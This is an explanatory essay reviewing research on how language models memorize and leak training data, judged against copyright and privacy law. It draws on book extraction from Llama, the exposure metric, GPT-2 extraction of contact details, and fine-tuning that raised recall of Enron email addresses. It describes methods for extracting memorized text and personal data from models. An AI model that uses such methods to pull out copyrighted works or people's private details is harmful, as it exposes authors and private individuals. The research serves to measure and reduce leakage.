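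Liu and colleagues ask why anyone would respect a paywall if an AI system will supply the text. Cooper gives several reasons why their method would be of little use to a reader. It needs the book to write the summaries. The matching words are scattered among invented ones in thousands of answers, and only somebody with the book could pick them out and put them in order. He estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book, while most of the novels cost less than $20 in a shop.

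This is convincing about replacing the book, but an author can prove infringement without showing that a copy replaces the whole book. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 354 consecutive words of *Between the World and Me* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs who sued Meta in *Kadrey*. This result does not contradict the experts' evidence in that case, because it concerns a different model that researchers had trained further. But it suggests that tests on an unmodified chatbot can miss a great deal of memorized text.

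Liu and colleagues also argue that weak safeguards should count against a developer who claims fair use. In the Google Books case, the judges were impressed by how well Google protected its scans from hackers. A judge who applied the same reasoning to a language model would ask how much text people could extract despite its safeguards, and the long passages are better evidence of that than the coverage scores.

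### When a model contains a copy

If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, the developer may have infringed copyright by creating the model, even if nobody prompts it for the book. A company that downloads the weights to its server would make another copy. Fair use might excuse either one. If it doesn't, an American court could order the model destroyed, as courts have done with pirated DVDs. Liu and colleagues add that copyright is territorial. A British court cannot rule on copying during training in the United States, but it might be able to rule on a model available in Britain that contains a copy.

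The Munich court found copies of the lyrics in OpenAI's models. In the same month, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it was trained on. American courts have not yet had to decide this question. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told The Atlantic for *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request.

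Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that American judges will take a practical approach under current law. A model will probably count as containing a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes. Lemley represented the developers in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

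Extraction probability fits this test well because it measures how many tries it takes to extract a passage. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would surely qualify, since the first few words are enough to extract it, but a book that appears only as scattered five-word matches in 30,000 answers would not. Counting only exact copies can make a developer look safer than it is, because a passage that takes a thousand tries to extract exactly might come out nearly identical on the first try.

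Fine-tuning makes the test harder to apply. Liu and colleagues measured 92% coverage for the original Llama 3.1 405B. After Meta trained the model as a chatbot, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, not far above the level they found for unrelated books. Their own fine-tuning brought it back to between 50% and 80%. If judges consider only what an ordinary user can easily extract, they might find a copy in the original model and none in the chatbot, even though much of the text seems to have been in both.

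## Copied characters, plots and code functions that share few words

A writer can copy a novel without keeping any of its sentences. Suppose a novel is about a lighthouse keeper who forges letters from his drowned brother to convince their mother that the brother is alive, until the postmistress discovers the forgery and blackmails him. A chatbot then writes a story about a railway signalman with a drowned brother, forged letters, a blackmailing postmistress and the same ending. The two texts might not share five consecutive words, so every score that counts matching text would be close to zero.

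Under American law, this sort of copying can infringe copyright. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), an appeals court explained that copyright must reach beyond the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The playwright who sued still lost, because her play and the film had little in common beyond a general situation and some stock characters.

### A novel and a news report

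How far copyright protection extends beyond a work's exact wording depends on the work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that American courts first set aside everything copyright does not cover, such as facts, ideas, working methods and the standard elements of a genre. The work has "thick" protection if a lot of original expression remains and "thin" protection if only a little does.

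A novel usually has thick copyright protection, so someone who rewords it completely may still infringe by keeping its distinctive characters, their relationships and the structure of the story. A news report is mostly fact, so its protection is thin and covers only identical or nearly identical copying. If a chatbot rewords a report that a factory will close in March with the loss of 300 jobs, a low overlap score correctly suggests no infringement, but the same score would be misleading for the signalman story.

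Haviv and colleagues describe an author who sued CBS over a television programme that used his research on the gangster John Dillinger. He lost because anyone may reuse historical facts and theories, although he owned his way of telling the history.

Protection can also change over time. An element that many authors adopt may become a convention of the genre and lose protection, though fame alone does not make a character generic. A character may also gain protection as its author develops it through a series.

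Haviv and colleagues base their legal analysis mainly on American law. In its furniture ruling, the EU Court of Justice refused to give less original works weaker protection, so European judges could not use a sliding scale in quite this way. They might often reach similar results, because a factual report contains fewer creative elements to copy.

### What memorization tests overstate and miss

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for copyright infringement. Memorization tests overstate the risk of infringement when they find generic or factual text. Phone numbers and secret keys are good evidence that a model has memorized something, but copyright does not protect them. The tests also miss a model that rewords a novel but keeps its characters. Haviv and colleagues also point to image generators, which can draw a recognisable Super Mario without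 reproducing any particular training picture.

They recommend judging the output instead, by asking whether it resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance is literal, whether it persists across prompts, and whether a model without access to the work would have produced something similar.

This seems right about outputs, though the paper only gives examples and does not measure how often each error occurs. The boilerplate that Carlini and his co-authors extracted from ChatGPT supports the first complaint. But the word-matching test on Llama 3.1 70B found *Harry Potter*, the sort of text that copyright protects most strongly.

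### Whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if one can reconstruct from it an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They argue that such a model is a "copy" of the work in the copyright-law sense, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text. They take no position on whether such copies infringe.

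Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is not a neutral tool, because training makes it much better at producing some texts than others. They were answering people who blame the prompt when a model reproduces a text. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, had joked that the *New York Times* should sue the toothpick company, because a toothpick contains the day's paper if you measure it precisely enough and translate the measurement into English.

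Haviv and colleagues say that extraction does not prove that the model holds a copy, because testers also supply information. For example, to extract passages from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues prompted the models with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare a model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The file contains all the document's information, but it is arguably not a copy, because nobody can read it.

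This objection is strong when the prompt contains most of the answer, as in OpenAI's thirteen-question riddle, which is close to Cowen's toothpick. It is weaker when the prompt is short. GEMA's lawyers needed only a song's title to get its lyrics, and the opening words of *Harry Potter* were enough to get the book's text from Llama. If a password that short opened an encrypted file, most people would say that the file contained the book.

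The two papers conflict less over the signalman story. Cooper and Grimmelmann count only an exact or nearly exact copy as memorization, so by their definition a model that can only retell the plot has not memorized the novel. An author who wanted to sue over the retelling would have to base the case on the model's output, as Haviv and colleagues recommend.

### Events and characters from well-known novels

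In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this kind of copying. They chose 118 novels that CliffsNotes, a publisher of study guides, had summarized, and used GPT-4 to list about twenty important events from each novel. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story.

A smaller model checked which of the listed events appeared in each story, and a program searched the story for names of characters who were not already in the prompt. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of the listed events, and as copying characters if it contained more than three of those names. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 words from a novel and counted the continuation as near-verbatim copying if its ROUGE-L score against the novel's next 50 words exceeded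 0.8.

| Model | Near-verbatim | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, matching phrases blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The third row is still useful, although developers have long since replaced these models. Chen and colleagues used a filter that rejects any token that would complete a short run of words from the protected books. It removed nearly all the near-verbatim copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. A developer who tested this filter only with an overlap score would think it had almost solved the problem. An overlap score would be similarly misleading about the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because near-verbatim copying fell while the copying of events and characters rose.

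The columns are not directly comparable, since the near-verbatim test covered only 16 books and each test had its own threshold. Some of the reported event copying is probably false, because people who checked a sample of the stories rejected about a third of the events that the automatic detector reported. A negative control would show how many stories pass the threshold by chance.

The character score agreed much better with human readers, but it searches only for names. It therefore still depends on matching words, although very distinctive ones, and American copyright does not protect a name by itself. A story that gave four names from *Harry Potter* to entirely new characters would count as copying, but the signalman story would not, because the chatbot changed the names.

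### Using a language model to judge similarity

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, use a language model as the judge instead. Their system, PSALM, gives GPT-5-nano a source passage and another model's output and asks for ten scores. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and fictional world. The other four cover parody, pastiche, quotation and the use of stock elements, which are reasons a similarity might be lawful.

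The judge reaches each score by answering five or six narrower questions. For characters, it compares personality traits, development, relationships, background, behaviour and role in the story. It combines the answers using weights stated in its instructions and chooses one of five verdicts, worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Shared personality traits count for much more than a shared role, because any novelist may write about a mentor or a villain.

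These weights make distinctive content count for more, which an overlap score cannot do. But Scharrenberg and Sun based the weights on their own reading of case law and literary theory, and did not adjust them to match decided cases. They acknowledge this, and anyone can change the weights.

The final scores also match EU law only loosely. Scharrenberg and Sun describe the European test as "substantial similarity", rely partly on American cases about plots and characters, and ask the judge for an overall verdict. The furniture ruling instead requires a comparison of particular creative elements, so a European court might learn more from PSALM's answers to the narrower questions than from its final scores.

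### What remained after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun used PSALM to test whether a model that had stopped reciting a book would also stop imitating it. They used language models to translate out-of-copyright passages by eleven pre-1900 Dutch authors into English and modern Dutch. They then fine-tuned separate English and Dutch versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on roughly 500 requests for a scene, each paired with the matching real passage.

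Next, they tried to make the models forget about 130 of the passages. They used Negative Preference Optimisation, a form of further training that makes selected answers less likely while trying to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Developers call this unlearning. The scores for the passages the models were supposed to forget were as follows:

| Score | Before fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After unlearning |
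|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | exact matches 0; other scores about 0.15–0.20 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | about 0.15–0.35 |

The fine-tuned models recited the passages almost word for word. Their high style scores therefore add little information, since a copied passage has the same style as the original.

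After unlearning, word overlap fell further than the style and content scores, and some outputs still had characters or fictional worlds very similar to those in the source. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that a model can pass every overlap test and still "tell the same story in the same way".

The averages support this only partly, because three of the four style and content scores were already higher than word overlap before fine-tuning. In English, the content score started at 0.21 and ended between 0.15 and 0.35, so on some measures the model may have been no closer to the books than before fine-tuning. The Dutch results are more convincing, because the style score rose from 0.08 before fine-tuning to at least 0.25 after unlearning, and the content score rose from 0.04 to at least 0.15.

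The prompts may explain some of this remaining similarity. According to the paper's method description, the original models received prompts about general themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received the training questions, which mention characters, settings or events from the source. However, an appendix refers to shared prompts, so the paper is not entirely consistent on this point. Details in a prompt can bring the output closer to the source even if the model has memorized nothing. Cooper raised the same objection to Liu and colleagues' summaries.

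Scharrenberg and Sun also report that none of the unlearned models became statistically equivalent to the originals. But their supporting table compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and covers the passages the models were supposed to keep.

### Whether people would agree with the judge

To test the judge, Scharrenberg and Sun prepared 50 pairs of short texts, five for each score, and decided in advance how similar each pair should be. GPT-5-nano scored every pair five times, and 237 of the 250 scores came within 0.2 of the intended one. It was very reliable on clearly different and nearly identical texts, but less reliable on close but imperfect matches. For example, pairs of characters that should have scored 0.8 received 0.64 on average.

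These results show that the judge applies its instructions fairly consistently, but not that a lawyer, a literary scholar or an ordinary reader would agree with its scores, because Scharrenberg and Sun did not compare them with independent human judgements. They call such a comparison the most pressing next step. It should be feasible, since they cite an earlier story-comparison system whose scores correlated with human ratings of plot and character at 0.72 to 0.85.

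Language models translated all eleven authors' work and may have given the texts similar sentence structures and connecting words. Some of what GPT-5-nano recognises as an author's style could therefore be the translator's.

### Copying style

A more basic objection to the style scores is that copyright does not protect style as such. Haviv and colleagues list artistic styles such as Surrealism and Cubism among the abstract ideas that anyone may use, but Chen and colleagues write that copying an author's style can infringe copyright. Scharrenberg and Sun take a position in between and argue that originality may appear in an author's distinctive way of expressing ideas.

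That is true of the words in a particular passage, but PSALM's style score also covers habits such as sentence length, punctuation and formality. Two novelists who both like long sentences and formal words could score highly even if neither copied the other. The score for narrative voice also depends partly on whether both texts use the first person, which nobody can own.

Vocabulary and sentence structure are often distinctive enough for researchers to identify an anonymous author, but that does not make them creative choices that copyright protects. If a chatbot wrote a new story in Ali Hazelwood's style, with different characters and events, a high style score would be weak evidence of infringement. The scores for characters and plot measure something closer to what American judges compare, provided that the shared elements are detailed enough.

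Style scores could still help a developer find outputs to check more closely. An author might also reasonably worry about a flood of imitations, but that concern is closer to the market competition argument that interested Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*.

### Code that behaves the same

Similarity is easier to check in computer code, because a tester can run two programs and compare the results. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for models that reproduce what training code does but write it differently. They tested functions, named sections of a program that perform a particular task.

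Meeus and colleagues gave each model the first line of a function and some of the code before it, and the model wrote the rest. An AI coding agent then prepared ten tests and ran the original function and the model's version in each. It compared everything a user or another program could observe, including returned values, error messages and changes to files. The researchers treated the two versions as equivalent if they behaved identically in at least 80% of the valid tests.

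A competent programmer might write an equivalent function without having seen the original, so Meeus and colleagues ran the same test on a reference model. For OLMo 3, this was a version saved before the late stage of training that included the tested code. They counted a function as functionally memorized only if the later model passed, the earlier one failed, and the later model's code shared little text with the original.

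One function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with a completely different structure that matched the original's behaviour in 80% of the tests, while the reference model's version matched in none. The text overlap between OLMo's function and the original was 0.26, below the 0.75 that Meeus and colleagues required for a near-verbatim match.

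By this measure, OLMo 3 32B had functionally memorized 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the programming language and dataset. The 7B version had memorized 0.7% to 2.8%, and two older models had memorized 0.3% to 0.5%. Near-verbatim memorization, measured against the same reference models, was 0.3% to 1.0%.

The two tests mostly found different functions. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that running the code flagged, and 66.9% of the functions with similar text did not behave equivalently. One of these simulated dust spreading across a grid. The model copied it almost exactly but replaced a value where the original added to it, and the two versions agreed in only 70% of the tests.

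### How much of this is memorization

The percentages apply only to functions that Meeus and colleagues selected with a language model, not to code in general. The model looked for functions whose logic an owner might want to keep confidential, and only 7% to 10% of those it examined qualified. The selection was imperfect, since the dust simulation looks like a solution to a programming puzzle, which the model was supposed to exclude.

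The reference model is also an imperfect control, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The later version of OLMo had trained on much more than the functions in the test, so it may simply have become better at programming. Even without that extra training, the reference model could write equivalent versions of up to 6.3% of the functions in one language, C.

Python functions that OLMo reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The model may have learned a method from dozens of programmers without memorizing any one programmer's function. A company whose private code appeared only once in the training data might therefore face a lower risk of having it reproduced than the headline rates suggest.

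Running the tests takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also tried language models as judges. The best one found 68% of the equivalent functions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the functions in that experiment were equivalent, so roughly two in five of those it flagged would be false alarms. With a different prompt, the same judge found only 37% of the equivalent functions while still wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The prompt made this much difference on a task with correct answers to check against, so scores for literary style need at least as much caution.

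### Why the same function is not automatically infringement

The American Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, however an author describes it. For example, the first programmer to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit does not own the conversion, and any other correct function must return the same numbers. Meeus and colleagues write that the leak of any of the functions they selected would be "a real-world IP violation", which goes too far as a statement about copyright.

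Copyright can protect the way a programmer writes and organises code, except for the parts that efficiency or compatibility requires. A rewritten function might therefore infringe if it kept a creative structure, which a test that compares only behaviour cannot detect. Even word-for-word copying of functional code can be lawful. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Google made fair use of Java declarations, the lines that programmers use to call ready-made functions. The court assumed that copyright covered these declarations, although Haviv and colleagues describe them as unprotected.

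Whether two functions behave the same way matters more for trade secrets, which can include a method as well as the code that implements it. The functions in this study came from open training datasets, so most were probably not secret. But Meeus and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on users' coding sessions, which may include a company's private code. If a model revealed a bank's rules for detecting fraud, a criminal could use them even if the model had changed the bank's variable names.

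## Phone numbers, secret keys and biographies: privacy leakage

Phone numbers, passwords and API keys (strings that programs use to access online services) are usually much shorter than the fifty tokens of the standard memorization test. The text around them adds little to the harm, because someone who learns a stranger's home address, for example, can go there without reading the rest of the document.

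*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar et al., 2026) describes a leak as a link between a person and a value, such as a number or date. The date "May 15, 1968" is harmless by itself, but beside a name it can help a thief impersonate that person. A tester therefore has to check whom the text is about and whether the value is right, and counting matching words doesn't check either of these.

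### Ranking a secret among all possible secrets

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provided a measure of how much a model memorizes short secrets. In one experiment, the researchers added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it supplied the rest. The model was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored everything, yet it had memorized a number that was useless for predicting financial news.

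They proposed a metric called exposure to measure this kind of memorization. The tester inserts a random secret into the training data, trains the model, and calculates the probability the model gives to every secret that could have been inserted in the same place. The tester then sorts these candidates from most to least probable, and the true secret's position is its rank.

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

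A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ candidates, and log₂(10¹⁰) is about 33.2:

| Rank of the true number | Exposure | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | the right number on the first guess |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | the right number within a thousand guesses |
| 10,000,000 | 10.0 | about as much as knowing three of the digits |
| 5,000,000,000 | 1.0 | nothing beyond chance |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs if they try candidates in the order the model ranks them. A number the model has never seen is equally likely to appear anywhere in that ranking, so unseen candidates serve as a negative control.

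Exposure also detects partial leaks. If a model has stored nine of a phone number's ten digits, an exact-match test reports no leak, although an attacker could find the right number in at most ten calls. The true number would probably rank in the top ten, which gives an exposure of at least 29.9.

Exposure can detect secrets that the model would not produce by itself. In one experiment, the inserted number, 281265017, ranked first among a billion candidates. But the model assigned the highest probability to 0 as the first digit, so greedy decoding would have started with the wrong digit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore uses exposure on fine-tuned models to detect slight memorization that does not show in the generated text.

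Scoring ten billion candidates takes a long time, but a tester can estimate exposure from a sample. If 1,000 out of a million random numbers are at least as probable as the true one, the true number is in roughly the top 0.1%, and its exposure is −log₂(0.001), or about 10. Sampling works less well for strongly memorized secrets, because the sample may contain no number more probable than the true one. In that case, Carlini and colleagues estimate the rank by fitting a curve to the sampled probabilities.

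They also used exposure to test Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' emails. Even a secret they inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, too low for them to extract it. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) has since applied the metric to models that predict people's movements.

The highest possible exposure rises with the number of candidates. Carlini and colleagues see this as an advantage, because revealing one secret out of a vast number can do more damage than revealing one out of a few dozen. But the number of candidates is a poor measure of harm. A random 128-bit advertising identifier could have an exposure of 128. An HIV test result has two possible values, so its exposure could never be above 1, yet most patients would much rather have the identifier leaked. The tester also needs a list of candidates,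 which is easy to make for digits and very hard for a piece of gossip in an email.

### Text from a single document

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues looked for personal data that was in a model's training data. They defined a string as k-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. The spelling of a common word appears in millions of documents, but a phone number on somebody's homepage may appear in only one. The lower k is, the more the string points to a particular source.

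Researchers tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated a large amount of text, used several scores to select 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. OpenAI confirmed that 604 were memorized. Most were fairly standard text, including 109 extracts from news stories and 54 licences and similar notices. Outside the news, 46 samples named individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses.

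Only 16 of the 604 samples, or 2.6%, contained private individuals' contact details. In the most sensitive example, GPT-2 produced one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The total of 604 gives this sample the same weight as a software licence.

Some of the extracted text came from a single document, such as the usernames of six people in an online chat. But a single document can repeat the same text many times. One web page did this with Reddit links, and the largest GPT-2 model produced all the tested links that appeared at least 33 times on the page and none of those that appeared 17 times or fewer. For every one of these links, k was 1, because the definition counts documents, not repetitions within a document.

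A low k is a useful sign that text may be private, but it is often misleading. A random tracking code may appear in only one document without mattering to anyone, and a home address may still put the person who lives there in danger even if it appears on dozens of people-search sites. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a company that often mentions an upcoming product in private, so the product's name is common in its documents but may still be sensitive.

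The definition of k-eidetic memorization also leaves out false statements that a model assembles from true ones. For example, GPT-2 wrote about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer, an accusation that no training document contained.

### Biographies that researchers inserted

The researchers who studied GPT-2 could not control how often each fact appeared in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in that one model's training data also included inserted texts. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The team inserted most kinds of text 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and left some examples out for comparison. Together, the insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data.

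The private texts included fictional biographies, each giving a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random ID. Wei and colleagues also inserted the openings of real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and chats between people playing invented characters under random usernames.

The model had to either write a fact from a fictional biography or choose it from ten candidates (fifteen for email addresses). Some prompts contained the rest of the biography and others only the person's name. With the most context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time about biographies that appeared 16 times in its training data, but it did much worse with only the name.

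The results also depended on the kind of fact:

- The models reproduced email addresses accurately with every type of prompt.
- They could write the random ID after reading the whole preceding biography, but not from the name alone.
- Given a name and nationality, they chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for biographies they had seen very often. They were nearly perfect on the other facts.

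A single memorization rate for the whole biography would hide these differences, which matter a great deal to the person described. The success rates also include some correct guesses. Models that had never seen the biographies could often infer a nationality from a name, whereas nobody can guess a long random ID.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues reworded each biography every time they inserted it. When the prompt contained the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the missing fact fell from 100% to 89%. When the prompt contained only the name, the model was more accurate than the one that had seen exact copies. A verbatim test would be a poor way to find this leak, because the training data contained the same facts in many wordings.

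The chats leaked information about the written descriptions behind them. Each speaker had played a character from a short description, which Wei and colleagues left out of the training data. Given a description, the model picked the right username out of ten 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than chance at picking the description from the username.

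These models are small by current standards, and the researchers regard their attacks as showing only the minimum that the models had memorized. But the models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more repetitions to memorize the same text, and the finished model had forgotten text inserted only in the first quarter of training. Details from one old web page may therefore be at much less risk than those that a scraper keeps finding.

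### Correct answers that are only guesses

If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and the model answers "anna.berg@gmail.com", it may have memorized her address or guessed it from the way people usually choose addresses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often counted such guesses as memorization. They measured how much of the answer each prompt already contained, using the longest run of characters the two shared. For example, if a prompt contains the fax number 555-0142 and the answer is the phone number 555-0143, the prompt already contains six of the seven digits, or 86%.

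The study tested three multilingual mGPT models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (about 1.1% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (about 0.2%). On average, the prompts had already revealed 90% of the address or 85% of the phone number. There were hardly any successes when the prompt revealed less than half. With strong enough hints, the models could also produce email addresses that were not in their training data.

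Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the risk. This is convincing for the models they tested, which have up to 13 billion parameters. But a model might have memorized "anna.berg@gmail.com", and their method discards that address because it can't distinguish memorizing it from guessing it.

Other researchers have used prompts without names. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving an older model, GPT-J-6B, a blank email header 5,000 times. Its answers contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a large collection of the failed energy company's internal messages that was in its training data. The count includes only verified addresses, because a model can easily make up text that looks like an address. Even some verified addresses could be chance combinations of common names.

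Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested larger and newer models on the same emails. They asked for the addresses of 200 employees, none of which followed an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, surname. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented people. Then they trained the models to answer 1,052 factual questions, rewarding correct answers, and repeated the test. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

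| Model | Addresses found for 200 named employees, before → after training | Real addresses listed without names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

The models never produced an invented person's address, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused as often after the training as before. It seems to have become better at recalling addresses it had already memorized. Some of the addresses may still be guesses, since the filter would have missed one such as "bob.smith" for Robert Smith. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model's results from the point in training where it recalled the most, which makes the increase look somewhat larger.

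They say the training questions contain no personal information, but their printed example asks for a named person's birthday, one of the three kinds of data that Ha and colleagues set out to protect. The training may have given the models practice at connecting names with personal facts, so the experiment would be worth repeating with questions about chemistry or geography.

### A diver from Phoenix

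Email addresses and phone numbers can identify someone on their own, but ordinary facts can do the same in combination. Dora Sloan, one of the fictional people in Hubble, was born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968, attended a particular college and dives competitively. Suppose that a chatbot repeats these facts about an unnamed woman, and that a million living people were born in Phoenix. With some invented but plausible proportions, the number of people who fit falls quickly:

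| Fact | Proportion who fit | People expected to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Phoenix | – | 1,000,000 |
| Born on May 15, 1968 | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Attended the same college | 1 in 200 | 0.1 |

The last figure means there is only about a 10% chance that anyone else fits the description, even without the diving. None of the facts is rare by itself, so a program that searched for phone numbers, email addresses and names would find nothing.

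The same calculation can be done in bits, the unit of exposure. Picking one person out of a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Her date of birth supplies 14.6 bits, her sex 1 bit and the college 7.6 bits, for a total of 23.2 bits, which is more than enough.

Adding up the bits is valid only if the facts are independent. If we already know Dora was born in Phoenix, her American nationality adds almost nothing, because most people born there are American. A score that added a fixed weight for each fact would count much of the same information twice.

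### When European law treats someone as identifiable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of its explanatory introduction, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including singling them out. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost, the time required and the available technology. The description of Dora could therefore be personal data even without her name, if someone could realistically match it with alumni lists and diving results.

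In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident.

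Extraction tests are useful evidence, but a low memorization rate doesn't rule out a privacy leak. If a model reproduces only one passage in a million, but that passage contains a patient's diagnosis and address, the patient is still identifiable. Tests on the original model may also miss what someone could extract after training it further. Zhang and Mireshghallah's method more than doubled the number of addresses extracted from DeepSeek-V3.1. A regulator would have to decide whether people are reasonably likely to use such methods.

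Whether a text identifies someone can also depend on who has it. The Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key that linked the codes to people.

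The Court held that the comments were information about the commenters because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the commenters. The agency could identify them, and its duty to tell commenters who would receive their data depended on whether it could do so when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

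It is hard to give a passage a single score for how strongly it identifies someone, because that depends on what the reader already knows. "The vicar has asked for a second opinion on his heart" means little to a stranger but identifies one man to everyone in his village. A company might reasonably give the sentence a low score if only its own engineers could see it, but the developer of a public chatbot has to assume that some of the villagers use the chatbot.

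### Public details and wrong numbers

Identifying a person does not always harm them. A pharmacy's phone number is unique, and a model that recites it has probably memorized it, but the pharmacy wants strangers to call. A score based on uniqueness would treat that number like a private mobile number. The Enron addresses are also unique, but they presumably no longer receive mail because the company collapsed in 2001. Zhang and Mireshghallah still treat them as sensitive because the employees never agreed to their release.

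The person whose contact details GPT-2 produced had put them online for people interested in a software project. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can violate privacy by repeating such details in an unrelated conversation, even though they are not secret. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the principle that publishing something for one purpose does not make every other use harmless. To apply it, a tester needs to know why the details were online and who is asking for them, and the matching text contains neither fact.

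A leaked home address can put someone in danger. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including federal judges, who have received a growing number of death threats. The model always gave an exact birthday. It gave a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Consistent answers may still be wrong, so these figures do not measure how many real addresses the model had memorized.

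A wrong answer can be worse, because the address or number may belong to somebody else. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that the two chatbots had given a Spanish engineer's private number to people looking for pharmacies and other businesses. At least eight of them contacted him in three months. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a man who received calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly because Google's AI had misdirected them. The chatbots may have memorized these numbers, found them online or made them up, so the cases are evidence of harm but not of memorization.

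Ha and colleagues' tool, Whiteout, is meant to prevent leaks by training a model on about ten examples that link a person to a false birthday, email address or home address. The home addresses do not exist, so that visitors aren't sent to someone else's home. Afterwards the model might write the same sentence as before with a false address in it. A near-verbatim test could still count that sentence as memorized, even though it no longer reveals the real address.

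## Hazardous knowledge: long textbook passages and single missing steps

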